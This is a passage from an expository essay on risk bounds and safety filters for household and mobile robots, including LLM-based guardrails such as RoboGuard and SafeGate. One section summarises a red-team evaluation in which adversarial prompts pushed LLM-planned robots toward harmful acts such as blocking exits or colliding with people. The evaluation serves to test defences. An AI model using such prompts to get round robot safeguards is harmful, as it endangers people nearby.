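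A bound that overestimates risk doesn't necessarily make the robot more cautious. The risk-aware controller, with its 1% risk limit, went closer to the edge than the older one with its 50.5% limit. It could move more freely under a lower limit because its formula used more information. In these simulations, though, the noise was exactly what the formula assumed.

The paper also includes a small risk budget for a car merging onto a motorway among ten others. The car would have to pass through five layers of increasing danger before a collision, and the designers limited the probability of crossing each. Multiplying the limits gives a collision risk of at most 0.05 × 0.15 × 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.6, or 0.09%, for each other vehicle and 0.9% for all ten. All 1,000 simulated merges were safe, and the car always pulled in behind the vehicle it would otherwise have hit. With a total limit of 12%, the car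 merged safely 914 times, and in about a quarter of those it pulled in ahead of that vehicle.

The noise effects in this budget were the largest values from 1,000 simulated trials. By the formula for the largest observed error, a new run has up to a 0.3% chance of exceeding any given one of these values, at 95% confidence, and the budget does not include that chance.

Other filters limit the worst outcomes instead of the probability of a violation. Singletary and colleagues require that the average of h over the worst 1% of outcomes stay high enough after each step. In their simulation of a cart balancing a pole, this kept the cart within its limits throughout the run. A filter that used the ordinary average often let the cart cross them, because good outcomes offset bad ones.

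### When the robot is unsure where things are

Besides noise in its own movement, a robot may face uncertainty about where people are. For example, a person who walks behind a door may come out on either side. The robot can represent this uncertainty as a *belief*, which is a probability distribution over the possible states, and store it as a list of sampled positions. With a *belief-based barrier function*, the robot calculates h for each sample, ranks the results, and keeps a value near the bottom of the ranking non-negative, so that most of the possible positions are safe.

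With a risk limit of 10% and 95% confidence, the robot needs at least 29 samples, because 0.9²⁹ is just under 0.05. With exactly 29, it has to use the lowest value of h, but with enough additional samples it can ignore a few of the lowest values.

Han, Vahs and Tumova (2025), in *Risk-Aware Robot Control in Dynamic Environments Using Belief Control Barrier Functions*, tested such filters on a simulated underwater robot that had to avoid another moving object without new measurements of it. They ran each method 100 times with 200 samples. With the low-ranked value, 3 runs ended in a collision and the rest succeeded. With an average over the worst 10%, there were no collisions, but 9 runs timed out. With the average over all samples, 54 runs ended in a collision. Using 5,000 samples didn't help that last method, which then had 72 collisions, because the extra samples made its estimate of the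 average more accurate but the average was the wrong quantity to control.

The robot's belief itself can be wrong. When the object moved 20% faster than the robot assumed, the low-ranked filter had 11 collisions in 100 runs. The researchers then lowered its target risk from 10% to 1%, which left a margin of nine percentage points for errors in the belief, and it had only one collision. Someone has to choose that margin, and it covers belief errors only up to a certain size.

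Han and colleagues' 10% limit applies to the risk at each instant, not over a whole run. Their proof also assumes that a permitted action always exists. The tea robot's budget has a separate entry for that assumption.

### Conformal prediction and the task the user picks

*Conformal prediction* sets an error margin from past runs without assuming any particular noise distribution. The engineer records the largest error in each of 99 calibration runs and uses the largest of these as the margin. If the next run comes from the same source, each of the 100 runs is equally likely to have the largest error, so the new run's error has at most a 1% chance of exceeding the margin. With 999 calibration runs, the engineer can use the tenth-largest error and get the same 1% bound.

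The method needs only 99 runs, compared with 299 for the earlier formula, because its guarantee is weaker. Its 1% is an average over all the sets of calibration runs the engineer might have collected. If the 99 runs happen to go smoothly, the margin is too narrow, and the manufacturer may ship it in every robot. The chance that the true rate for a given set exceeds 1% can be as high as 0.99⁹⁹, or about 37%.

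*Distribution-Free Probabilistic Environmental Control Barrier Functions with Application to Adaptive Cruise Control* (2026) addresses this problem for a car following another. If the controller keeps using a single calibration set, the guarantee has to hold for that set, not just on average across calibration sets. The tea robot's extra 200 runs provide the same kind of guarantee.

The promised error rate is an average over tasks, and more runs don't change that. Suppose 2% of the calibration trips cross a thick carpet, and the error exceeds the margin on half of those and on no others. The overall rate is 1%, as promised, but an owner whose trips all cross a thick carpet gets a rate of 50%. The calibration runs came from a mix of homes and tasks, and the owner's trips are not a random sample of that mix. The 299 clean runs and every entry in the risk budget have the same limitation.

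One remedy is to calibrate each group of tasks separately. With ten groups, a 1% risk bound at 95% confidence for each would take 2,990 runs in total. The conditions in a capability description, such as "the mug is full" or "the floor is carpeted", are a natural way to define the groups. The robot can then look up the group for a request, and refuse or ask when there is none. But grouping only helps if someone identified the relevant conditions in advance, which is difficult because a taskable system is meant to accept requests that nobody foresaw.

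### How close published systems come

A complete system would take a user's task, decide whether to accept it, enforce the constraint, and report one risk figure for the whole run that includes errors in the model, perception and the backup controller. The filter by Cherenson and colleagues comes close. At each decision, it considers 50 times at which the vehicle could switch to the backup controller and simulates 1,000 futures for each, with random disturbances and obstacle positions drawn from the robot's belief. It counts near misses as failures to allow for a limited difference between the simulated and real distributions. It picks the latest switching time that keeps the total risk within the limit, including the risk that the backup controller fails later.

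The result is a single risk figure with a confidence level, but it applies to only one decision, and a 7.5-second run contains 150. With a limit of 5%, only 22 of 25 simulated runs were safe, a failure rate of 12%. The authors acknowledge that the uncertainty compounds and suggest lowering the limit over time so that the total stays fixed.

That may be hard to do in practice, as the vehicle that never reached its goal shows. Because the filter chooses among 50 switching times, it requires 99.98% confidence for each. At that confidence, 1,000 clean simulations can only show that the failure probability is below about 0.85%. The limit was 1%, and the backup controller's own risk took up half of it, leaving about 0.5% for the ordinary policy. The filter could therefore never approve that policy, even if all 1,000 simulations were clean. Approval would have required about 1,700 clean simulations.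 Dividing a 5% limit equally among 150 decisions would leave 0.03% for each, which by the same arithmetic requires more than 50,000 clean simulations per switching time.

The filter also doesn't estimate in advance whether the vehicle can do its task. For the racing car, the researchers used an unverified backup controller they had designed by hand, so the guarantee covers only the next half second.

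Akella and colleagues combined measurement and simulation differently and tested the result on hardware. They measured the model error, added random errors of up to that size to the simulator, and ran their controller 300 times, which supports a simulated success rate of at least 99% with 95% confidence. They did not combine this figure with the 0.5% risk per time step from model error. Over 200 steps, that risk alone would add up to 100%, making the combined bound useless. If they instead used the largest model error in each run, 368 real and 368 simulated runs would support a 1% limit on each of the two risks, with a joint confidence of 95%.

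Even then, the sum would not quite be a bound on the real risk. The simulator draws a new random error at each step, so errors in opposite directions largely cancel out. If each error is at most 1 centimetre in either direction, they typically add up to about 8 centimetres over 200 steps. A real robot with a worn wheel might drift 1 centimetre to the same side at every step and end up 2 metres off course. The simulator would almost never produce such a run, even though each error is within the margin. A barrier filter handles this better because it allows for the worst error at every step.

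The hardware tests had no failures in 40 runs of the wheeled robots and 10 runs of a four-legged robot. By themselves, those runs support upper bounds on the failure rate of about 7% for the wheeled robots and 26% for the four-legged one.

The certified controller by Narendra and colleagues also pursues the goal and declines requests it can't certify. But its error bounds have no probability attached, so its certificate can't contribute a number to a risk budget. None of these three systems has a reported end-to-end risk figure for a task chosen by a user. Another group may have built one that does, but they would have the same difficulty finding enough test runs that resemble the user's task.

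## Whether evidence from simulation holds on the real machine

A simulator can supply the missing test runs. It can run thousands of tea deliveries overnight without any risk of scalding someone. But the real robot may behave differently from the simulated one, a difference engineers call the *simulation gap*.

Some researchers think engineers can compare the simulated robot with the real one and cover the difference with a safety margin. Others object that the simulator leaves out the most dangerous situations. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (2025), a survey, lends some support to the objection. It describes the gap between simulation and reality as many smaller gaps, each due to a physical effect that simulators don't reproduce accurately.

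The tea robot's simulator could have both kinds of error. If it uses the wrong friction for the hallway floor, a few real trips will show how large the error is. If it treats the mug as a solid block, the simulated robot never spills tea, and comparing simulated and real positions won't reveal the omission.

### One margin for all situations

Akella and colleagues, who took the largest of 600 errors as the margin for their wheeled robots, began each comparison by sending a robot to a random point in its arena. The computer recorded where the robot had stopped and picked a random speed and turning rate. It gave this command to the robot and to a simple model that has only a position and a heading, and compared the two after about a thirtieth of a second. The largest difference was 0.198, in a unit that combines metres with radians. The enlarged model is then

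next state = model's prediction + d, where ‖d‖ ≤ 0.198

The researchers used the same simple model for a four-legged robot. A separate walking controller turned each speed command into leg movements, and each comparison covered a tenth of a second. After 100 comparisons, they were 95% confident that at least 97% of new errors would be no larger than the largest error in those 100.

They then developed both controllers only in simulation, trying at least ten versions for each robot before one passed. Trying many versions makes a lucky pass more likely, but 20,000 further simulated runs confirmed the result for the final controllers. On hardware, the wheeled robot had to reach one of three goals among ten fixed obstacles and three moving robots. The four-legged robot had one goal and five obstacles. All 50 hardware runs succeeded without further tuning.

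The margin is very large for such a short step. At its top speed of 0.2 metres per second, the wheeled robot moves less than 7 millimetres and turns at most about 0.1 radians in one step. A filter that allowed for the full position error at every step would have to assume that the robot might slide at 6 metres per second, 30 times its top speed. The simulated tests could still succeed because random errors mostly cancel out.

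An owner's tea robot that crosses a thick carpet on every trip faces *distribution shift*, which means it meets a different mix of situations in use than in its tests. If no situation becomes more than k times as common as it was in the sample, the share of errors above the margin grows at most k-fold. A rate of 0.5% could rise to as much as 10% for a task that makes some situations 20 times as common. If the sample contained no carpets, k is infinite and the bound gives no information.

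### A margin that depends on the situation

A slow roll in a straight line doesn't need the same margin as a sharp turn. Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap (2024), in *Towards Mitigating Sim2Real Gaps*, introduced the *simulation-gap function*, which gives a separate margin for each state and action. They extended it to simulators with random noise in *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions* (2026). For each state variable, such as the robot's position along the hallway, the function γ (gamma) satisfies

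|average next value in the simulator − next value in the model| ≤ γ(x, u)

The engineer picks sample states so densely that every possible state lies within a distance r of one of them. For each sample and each action, the simulator runs the same step many times, and the computer compares the average result with the model's prediction. It then fits a simple function that lies above the difference at every sample. Between samples, the bound relies on a smoothness constant L, which limits how much these quantities can change per unit of distance. The result is

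γ(x, u) = fitted function + L r + δ₂

The allowance δ₂, and a similar allowance δ₁ that raises the fitted function, cover the error in averages from a finite number of runs. Let M be an upper limit on the variance of the simulator's results, and n the number of runs per step. The bound is then valid with probability at least 1 − β₁ − β₂, where

β₁ = M/(δ₁² n) and β₂ = 2M/(δ₂² n)

The main experiment simulated a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot, in Gazebo, with M = 0.007 and n = 1,000 for its position. The paper lists both allowances as 0.01 metres, but the published probability of 99.16% follows if they are 0.05. The margin for position was about 11 centimetres. If the allowances are 0.05 metres, they make up about 10 centimetres of the margin and the term L r only about 2 millimetres, so denser sampling would barely reduce it. Halving both allowances would cut the margin by 5 centimetres,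 but keeping the same probability would take 4,000 runs per step.

Denser sampling helps more where L is large. For the TurtleBot's heading, L r makes up about a fifth of the margin. But the TurtleBot has three state variables, so halving the spacing takes eight times as many samples.

The engineer has to know M and L beforehand. Sangeerth and colleagues estimate both from simulator data, and if either estimate is too low, the margin may be too small.

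A controller based on the earlier function, which ignored random noise, caused 44 collisions in 1,000 simulated runs from one starting point. With the new function, there were none. However, the theorem covers only the average path, with a probability of about 96% for all three variables together. The average path could run safely down the middle even if half the runs hit the left wall and half hit the right one.

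The TurtleBot moves at most 1 centimetre in a time step of 0.01 seconds, so it can't be sure of making progress if an error of 11 centimetres may push it back at every step. The paper leaves out details of the controller that might explain how the robot still makes progress. Comparisons over longer steps would probably give a more useful margin, because the robot would move further relative to the noise.

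So far, this group has compared simple models with simulators and assumed that the simulators are close to reality. *Quantification of Sim2Real Gap via Neural Simulation Gap Function* (Sangeerth and Jagtap, 2025) replaced the fitted function with a neural network but still used simulators. The work took about a day and a half of computing for a robot with two state variables. The 2026 paper leaves measurements on real robots to future work. The TurtleBot has 441 possible actions, so testing each one 1,000 times on the real robot, at ten seconds per test, would take 51 days for a single sample state.

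### A good record in one simulator

Other engineers train the controller under a wide range of simulated conditions instead of measuring the gap. In *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment*, Curcio, Cao and Caccamo (2026) trained neural networks to balance a pole on a cart and to fly a drone with four rotors. Each training stage widened the range of starting states. A network advanced only if simulated tests showed, with 99% confidence, that it broke a constraint or missed its performance target in at most 1% of runs. By the formula for clean runs, this takes 459 runs without a failure.

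The final networks worked on real machines, even in wind from a powerful fan. A conventional drone controller, whose mathematical proof relied on a simplified model, failed in the same wind.

The four networks from the first stage had passed the same kind of test, but three failed when the researchers checked whether they were ready for use. One could not balance the pole, and both drone networks failed to complete a course in a second, more detailed simulator. The course may have taken the drones outside the small range of states for which they had passed the test. Curcio and colleagues conclude that a network needs a large verified range to work on a real machine. Four networks are little evidence for this, but they show that a failure rate below 1% in one simulator may not carry over even to another simulator.

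### Correcting many simulated trials with a few real ones

Testers can also use real trials to correct the simulator's average. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, repeat n real trials in simulation under matching conditions and run N further trials in simulation only. If Y is the score of a real trial and f the score of its simulated counterpart, their estimate of the real average is

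average of (Y − f) over the n pairs + average of f over all n + N simulations

The first part, called the *rectifier*, corrects the simulator's bias. In one experiment, the real scores averaged 0.246 and the matching simulated scores averaged 0.188, so the simulated scores were too low by 0.058 on average. Adding this difference to the average of all simulated scores, about 0.175, gives a corrected estimate of 0.233. The confidence interval is valid even if the simulator is poor, provided all the trials come from the same mix of situations.

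The robot arm in that experiment had learned to put a tomato on a plate. The researchers tested it on about 120 other objects, mostly toy kitchen items, and made a 3D model of each from a single picture. With 60 paired trials and 700 extra simulated ones, the 90% confidence interval shrank from 0.187 to 0.16. Reaching that precision took over 25% fewer real trials than it would have without simulation. The reduction was over 20% in a test of π0, a vision-language-action model.

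The savings depend on how well the simulator predicts individual trials. The correlation between real and simulated scores was about 0.7 in the first experiment and 0.59 in the second. In a third, with easier starting positions, it was −0.05, and simulation didn't help. The real robot scored 0.983 on average, so its scores hardly varied (variance 0.014). The differences Y − f varied more (variance 0.029), and simulation can only help when they vary less than the real scores.

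This is a serious limitation for safety, because the failures that matter should be rare. Suppose the real and simulated tea robots each spill tea in 1% of trials. Simulation then helps only if more than about half of the spills occur in the same trials. If most occur in different trials, using the simulator makes the estimate less precise, even though its spill rate is correct.

The survey *Physical AI* (2026) reports that the learned simulator WorldEval was assessed by how well its scores for four policies matched their real scores. A simulator can get such averages right, and rank the four policies correctly, without predicting which trip will end in a spill.

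The requirement of a single mix of situations is also hard to meet. Badithela and colleagues had to take their extra simulated objects from other collections. In the π0 experiment, simulated scores averaged 0.772 on the extra objects and 0.820 in the paired trials. The real scores averaged 0.825, but the corrected estimate comes to only 0.778. Some of this difference may be chance, but harder extra objects would also lower the estimate. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) uses the same kind of estimator with real scenes reconstructed from images by 3D Gaussian splatting. More realistic scenes may raise the correlation, but they don't ensure that the extra trials contain the right mix of objects.

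### Simulating a movement before making it

A simulator can also serve as a safety filter while the robot is in use. *Safety filtering of robotic manipulation under environment uncertainty* (Johansson, Lindmark and colleagues, 2025) proposes simulating each manipulation before the robot carries it out, for cases where the object's mass and friction are uncertain.

In one example, one robot arm lifts a box and hands it to another. The computer simulates the whole movement with a typical mass and friction. At every moment, it calculates a score from 0 to 1, where 1 means the box is about to slip or a motor has reached its limit. It picks the riskiest moments and recalculates the score at each one for 2,304 combinations of mass and friction. It then averages the scores at each of these moments, weighting each combination by its likelihood. The filter accepts the movement only if every average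 is below 0.75.

At first, the scores were 0.733 for slipping and 0.781 for the motors, so the filter rejected the movement. A real robot could then make a careful test movement to learn more about the box. The researchers assumed such a test had narrowed the range of likely values, and the scores fell to 0.319 and 0.367, low enough to pass.

An average score below 0.75 can still allow a high risk of slipping. Suppose a mug has a 50% chance of slipping, which scores 1, and otherwise scores 0.4. The average is 0.7, so the filter would let the robot lift it. An upper bound on the probability of slipping would be more useful, because engineers could add it to the risk budget.

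Recalculating single moments is fast but can be misleading, since a heavier box might have slipped earlier in the movement. Johansson and colleagues suggest running more full simulations. On their desktop computer, simulation ran only 1.8 times as fast as real time, so simulating a one-minute errand in full would take 33 seconds. They tested the filter only in simulation, without a fallback controller, and assumed perfect knowledge of the robot itself.

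### Contact, wear, people and unfamiliar homes

Any margin based on smoothness works poorly when the robot makes contact with objects. If the gripper closes 2 millimetres too high, the mug may slip instead of rising. Because such a small change in the state has a large effect, L becomes so large that a simulation-gap function is useless. A single margin doesn't need smoothness, but one slip in the sample could set the margin for every movement. Paired trials work better, because a real slip counts as a failure whatever the simulator predicts. The filter that simulates each movement is designed for contact, but it relies on the simulator to calculate friction correctly.

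The robot wears after the tests, so a margin based on them may be too small once a gripper pad has worn smooth. Wear is usually gradual, so the monitor that compares predicted with measured states can often detect it early. A test movement before lifting could also reveal a worn pad, because the grip would have less friction than expected.

People are harder to account for because they react to the robot. Someone may step aside for a slow robot but freeze in front of a fast one, so measurements made with a cautious controller may not apply to a less cautious one. Paired trials don't solve this, because a tester can copy a person's position into the simulator but not their intentions. Assuming a worst-case walking speed avoids the problem, because it doesn't require predicting how people will react.

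Whether evidence from simulation holds in an unfamiliar home depends largely on what the state includes. A simulation-gap function covers every state in its range, so it stays valid if a new task makes sharp turns more common, while a margin from random samples may not. But if the state doesn't describe the floor, neither method covers a carpet thicker than any in the tests. Likewise, paired trials with toy kitchen items don't show how the robot will handle wine glasses.

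### What data would settle the dispute

Researchers would have to fix their margins and predictions, then test real robots in homes that someone else has chosen. They should pair each real run with a simulated one so they can compare individual runs as well as averages. The tests should include worn robots and people following their usual routines.

One study described in *Physical AI* partly tests whether simulated results hold on real robots. It used over 1,600 real trials to check predictions based on the video model Veo, for eight versions of a policy on five two-armed tasks. The trials included unfamiliar conditions, and the study also examined whether the predictions could detect safety violations.

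Suppose a manufacturer claims that at most 1% of runs exceed its margin. If so, 300 runs in new homes should include at most about three such runs on average, compared with about 15 if the true rate is 5%. The causes also matter. If a floor is more slippery than expected, the simulator has the wrong value for something it already includes, and a new measurement can correct it. But adjusting existing values won't help if a toddler grabs the mug and the simulator has no toddlers. If a large share of the runs that exceed the margin involve something missing from the simulator, that would support the sceptics.

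The runs also have to come from many homes, because runs in the same home share its floors and people. A 1% limit at 95% confidence would therefore take 299 randomly chosen homes without a failure, not just 299 runs.

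## Whether the formal constraint says what the user means

Clean runs in 299 homes show only that the robot kept the constraint its engineers wrote down. Suppose the tea robot never brings a mug within half a metre of anyone, but in one home it sets the mug down where a toddler can pull it over a minute later. That run still counts as clean, because the constraint stopped applying once the robot delivered the tea. A safety proof has the same limitation, since even a correct proof gives no protection against a danger that the barrier function leaves out.

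A constraint can go wrong in three ways. Suppose a parent tells the robot, "Stay out of the nursery until the baby is awake."

- *Missing hazard.* The parent was thinking of noise and didn't mention that hot tea shouldn't go near the cot even when the baby is awake. If no engineer listed this either, the robot has no rule about it.
- *Mistranslation.* The robot may turn the sentence into the wrong formula. Temporal logic has two versions of "until". Under the weak version, the robot stays out until the baby wakes, or forever if the baby never does. The strong version also requires the baby to wake at some point, so a planner could satisfy it by waking the baby.
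- *Wrong grounding.* Grounding means attaching each symbol in a formula to a thing in the world. If the robot attaches "nursery" to the study next door, it can drive into the real nursery without violating its formula.

### Right logic, wrong objects

Translation programs have done much better at logic than at grounding, which means linking each symbol to the right thing. In tests reported in *GinSign* (2025), two earlier systems got the logical form right in 95–100% of cases. One of them, Lang2LTL, also tried to ground its symbols. When both the logic and the grounding had to be right, its score fell to 73.6% for traffic lights, 59.0% for search and rescue and 38.8% for a warehouse. *Verifiable Natural Language to Linear Temporal Logic Translation* (2025), a benchmark that also tests the two skills separately, warns that scores for logic alone overstate how well a translator works.

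On harder requirements, *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026) found that the language model GPT-4o produced a formula with the right meaning 14.7% of the time, even after seeing five examples. The paper's own system reached 27.8%. GPT-4o often wrote valid formulas whose symbols didn't match the ones it had been given or were made up. Newer models would probably score higher, but any made-up symbol is a serious error because a robot has no sensor reading for it.

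Designers can prevent made-up symbols by fixing the list of allowed symbols in advance. *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI* (2026) does this for a wheeled mine rover, whose commands may use only 36 basic conditions. A fixed list would be restrictive in a home, where a user couldn't express a rule about a cot if the list had no symbol for one.

### RoboGuard

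A designer who can't list every hazard in every home can write a few general rules and let a language model apply them to each scene. Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues (2025) took this approach in *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots*. Their system, RoboGuard, checks the plans of a robot whose planner is also a language model.

In the experiments, the rules told the robot to respect privacy, not to harm anyone physically and to avoid potentially hazardous areas. The designer also describes the robot's available actions. As the robot moves around, it builds a map of regions and objects. A second language model reads the rules and the map, reasons through them step by step, and writes temporal-logic constraints such as

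□ ¬goto(region_2)

which means "never go to region 2". This model never sees the user's request, so a malicious user can't talk it out of a rule.

A synthesis step then checks the planner's proposal against the constraints. It turns the constraints into an automaton, a state machine that tracks whether a sequence of actions is still acceptable, and feeds in the planned actions one by one. If the automaton ends in an accepting state, the robot carries out the plan. Otherwise, the robot follows the safety constraints instead. Ravichandran and colleagues describe this as following the user's wishes as far as safety allows, but in their published algorithm a single forbidden action is enough to discard the whole plan.

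Their theorem guarantees that the result satisfies the constraints, whatever the planner proposes. As they point out, the robot is therefore safe only to the extent that those constraints match what the designer means by safety.

RoboGuard was tested mainly against adversarial prompts, which are requests worded to get round a language model's safety training. The prompts covered seven harmful behaviours, such as blocking an emergency exit or colliding with a person, with ten wordings of each, and all 70 were tried in three simulated environments. The most effective kind of prompt produced an unsafe plan in 92.3% of cases without RoboGuard and 2.3% with it. The latter figure rose to 5.2% when the attacker could see the map and RoboGuard's internal state. RoboGuard allowed ten harmless tasks every time.

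On a real wheeled robot, RoboGuard blocked all 35 harmful requests and again allowed all ten harmless tasks. The harmful requests covered the same seven behaviours, each worded five ways, so they are weaker evidence than 35 unrelated requests would be.

The failures came from the constraints, not from the synthesis step. In some scenes, for example, the language model had to recognise that a hammer could be used as a weapon. In a separate test in the office building, removing the model's step-by-step reasoning raised the rate of unsafe plans from 4.3% to 12.8%. Also making its output more random raised the rate to 25.7%, even though the theorem held in all these versions.

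RoboGuard also depends on the map. In one test, the robot had no constraint about people until it detected someone. If its camera had missed that person, it would not have added the constraint. Ravichandran and colleagues add that their temporal logic may not suit cases where the robot's dynamics matter, such as braking without spilling tea.

### SafeGate and task safety contracts

RoboGuard can't ask the user a question. In *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems*, Obi, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026) argue that a robot should decide whether to accept a command before it plans anything. Their system, SafeGate, has six stages.

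In stage 1, a language model checks the task, the surroundings and the person being served for four kinds of hazard: physical, psychological, operational (the robot can't do the task safely) and consequential (the result is dangerous later). The mug within the toddler's reach is a consequential hazard. The model rates how severe and how preventable each hazard is, and lists important information it lacks.

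Stage 2 matches each hazard to a template stating conditions that would prevent it. The templates come from a library written by people. The library takes its categories from ISO 13482, the international standard for personal care robots, but it adapts the standard's ideas and does not encode its full text.

Stage 3 applies fixed rules in order:

1. If a severe hazard can't be prevented, reject the command.
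2. If it is unclear whether a severe hazard can be prevented, if a hazard has no template, if a critical fact is missing, or if the model is unsure about a critical hazard, defer to the user.
3. Otherwise, authorise the command.

For an authorised command, stage 4 combines the conditions from the templates into a *task safety contract*. *Invariants* must hold in every state, *guards* must hold before particular actions, and *abort conditions* stop the robot. A contract for the tea errand might have the invariant that a full mug stays nearly level, the guard that no small child can reach the spot where the robot is about to put the mug, and the abort condition that someone grabs the robot's arm.

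A planner then writes a plan, and stage 5 checks it with Z3, a solver that determines whether logical conditions can be true together. The check follows the plan action by action and records where the robot is, what it holds, and which objects are hot or sharp. If the planner can't repair a faulty plan within a set number of attempts, SafeGate rejects the task. Stage 6 checks the contract again while the robot works and stops the robot permanently after any violation.

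These checks happen only before and after each action. If "go to the table" is a single action, the robot could brush past a person in the hallway yet be at a safe distance at both checks. SafeGate would therefore need a safety filter that acts many times a second. A permanent stop is also not always safe, for example when the robot is holding hot tea over someone's lap.

### What the 230 tasks tested

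Obi and colleagues compared SafeGate with four alternatives on a benchmark of 230 commands, of which 83 were safe, 100 were unsafe and the rest were ambiguous. The alternatives were RoboGuard, SELP (a planner that derives its constraints from the command), and two language models without SafeGate's extra stages. SafeGate, RoboGuard and SELP all used GPT-4o.

| System | Safe tasks authorised | Unsafe tasks authorised | Ambiguous tasks deferred |
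|---|---|---|---|
| SafeGate | 92.8% | 0% | 28.3% |
| GPT-4o alone | 51.8% | 0% | 91.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash alone | 12.0% | 0% | 71.7% |
| SELP | 85.5% | 26% | cannot defer |
| RoboGuard | 74.7% | 39% | cannot defer |

SafeGate's advantage over the plain language models is that it rarely blocks safe commands. It deferred 9.2% of all tasks, but it made a decision on nearly three-quarters of the ambiguous commands when it should have asked. A command such as "bring the bottle to the person in the bedroom" is ambiguous because the bottle may contain juice or bleach.

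By the rule of three, zero errors on 100 unsafe commands imply a true error rate below about 3%, with 95% confidence. This assumes that users' commands resemble those in the benchmark. The benchmark commands were synthetic, and the group that assembled them also wrote the first template library, so the library may fit them better than it would fit real users' commands.

The benchmark covered only stages 1 to 3. Obi and colleagues tested the later stages on a real robot but reported those results only qualitatively. Stage 1 depends entirely on the language model. The rules in stage 3 are deterministic, but they use severity ratings and a list of unknown facts that come from the model. If the model misses a hazard, no rule applies to it and SafeGate may authorise the command by default. Stage 2 also has to determine whether a hazard described in words matches a template. The planner is based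 on a language model too, but the solver checks its output.

RoboGuard's 39% here is far higher than the 2.3% in its own evaluation, which used requests that clearly broke one of its three rules. Many of Obi and colleagues' hazards depend instead on missing information or on what happens after the task. In a further test in a household simulator, RoboGuard authorised 28 of 30 hazardous scenarios and SafeGate none, but the test included no safe scenarios, so a system that refused everything would also have scored perfectly. Together, the two evaluations suggest that a low rate of unsafe plans is weak evidence of how a system will handle kinds of hazard that the test didn't include.

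### From words to barrier functions

Some systems use a filter to enforce the constraints while the robot moves. In Khan, Andrev and colleagues' *Safety Aware Task Planning via Large Language Models in Robotics* (2025), one language model plans a task for several robots and another checks the plan for hazards. A separate program turns constraints such as "stay away from users" into barrier functions. In a demonstration with two robot arms, the required distance depended on whether the person nearby was a trained technician.

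In tests on 40 simulated tasks, the system, called SAFER, reduced safety violations by 47% with GPT-4o as the planner and by 77.5% with DeepSeek-R1. The 77.5% figure compares DeepSeek-R1 with SAFER to GPT-4o without it, so some of the improvement may come from the change of model. Another language model counted the violations, and its mistakes would affect both figures. By its count, GPT-4o with SAFER still had about 18 violations per task, and DeepSeek-R1 with SAFER had eight.

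### A navigation filter that fills in a form

Users can also give a filter its constraints directly. *From Words to Safety* (Feng, Zhang and Bansal, 2025) presents such a filter for mobile robots. GPT-4o turns each instruction into a form with fields for constraint type, object, minimum distance, maximum speed and maximum turning rate. For "be extra careful near the stairs", the robot counts as safe if it is either far enough from the stairs or moving slowly enough.

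The robot finds the object in its camera images and marks it on a map. At every step, the filter simulates many sequences of movements and looks for the one that keeps the largest safety margin at its worst moment. The filter replaces the robot's intended action only if that action leaves too little margin. Because the search covers only a short way ahead and a limited number of sequences, Feng and colleagues don't claim a formal guarantee that the robot can stay safe indefinitely.

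They gave GPT-4o 12 instructions five times each. It filled in the form correctly 52 times and asked for clarification the other eight times. In simulation with perfect sensors, the robot never broke a rule about where it could go, and it kept to rules about speed in 93% of runs. It reached its goal in 92% of runs with rules such as "avoid going beneath the table", but in only 60% of runs with vague instructions such as the one about the stairs. The vague instructions, which were tested in only ten runs, made the robot less useful but not less safe, at least by the researchers' interpretation of what the user meant.

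### One neural network for every constraint

A form limits users to constraints that fit its fields. In *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters*, Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2026) avoided this limit by training a neural network that takes the constraint as text, along with camera images and the robot arm's position. The network estimates how safe a proposed action is under that constraint, assuming the robot acts as safely as possible afterwards. If the estimate is too low, the filter evaluates other actions and picks the acceptable one closest to the original.

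In one test, the robot had to stack coloured blocks in a stated order, but its ordinary controller always reached for the wrong block first. With the filter, the robot followed the order in 80% of three-block runs but completed the stack in only 52%. With four blocks, it followed the order in 64% of runs and never completed the stack. Many failures came after the filter had guided the arm to the right block, for example because the arm knocked over blocks it had already stacked or moved out of the camera's view.

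The filter did worse at preventing collisions. When the robot had to move a block without touching certain objects, the filter reduced collisions from 76% of runs to 46%, but task success fell from 100% to 40%. In a table-wiping task, collisions fell from 84% to 72%, and the share of dirt wiped away fell from 62% to about 6%. A version of the filter that was given the exact positions of all objects still had a 46% collision rate in the block-moving task, so better perception would not solve the whole problem.

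The wording did affect the network's behaviour. In a separate test of the block-moving task, the arm touched an unnamed object in 74% of runs but a forbidden one in only 26%. When the instruction named a cube of a certain colour but the only block of that colour was a cylinder, the robot still obeyed the instruction in 64% of runs. The user may have wanted this, but the robot could also have asked. With Feng and colleagues' filter, an engineer can read the completed form and see which object the robot will look for. A neural network that turns words directly into a safety estimate has no intermediate step to check.

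Training a filter for constraints like "don't spill" also requires recognising when the robot has broken them. Tabbara and colleagues tested 11 vision-language models, which take both images and text, on 500 pictures of robot arms. The most accurate, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, correctly identified 95.2% of the safe situations but only 56.4% of the failures. They concluded that such models can't yet define what a safety filter should prevent, and used measured distances in their own training.

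### Risk fields for the task at hand

The danger from an object often depends on what the robot is carrying. A robot carrying a toy block only needs to avoid hitting a laptop on the table, but a robot carrying coffee should also avoid the space above the laptop. Sosa Guzmán, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding Object-to-Object Hazard Reasoning into 3D Risk Fields for Task-Conditioned Safety*, designed a filter that accounts for this without requiring the user to state a constraint.

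A vision-language model sees a picture of the scene and the user's request. It first decides whether to reject the task altogether, as with putting a metal cup in a microwave. Otherwise, it lists pairs of objects and a relation to avoid, such as "cup, laptop, avoid above". The computer finds the laptop in the picture, uses depth measurements to locate it in space, and extends its shape upwards into a pillar. It then smooths this region into a density ρ (rho) and calculates

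Γ(x) = 1 + ln(ρ_ref/ρ(x))/κ

at each point x. Here ρ_ref is the density chosen to mark the surface of the region, and κ (kappa) sets how far the region's influence extends. Γ (gamma) is 1 on the surface, less than 1 inside and more than 1 outside. The robot calculates Γ at the corners and faces of a box around the cup, so it notices if any of these points enters the region, and steers the cup around it.

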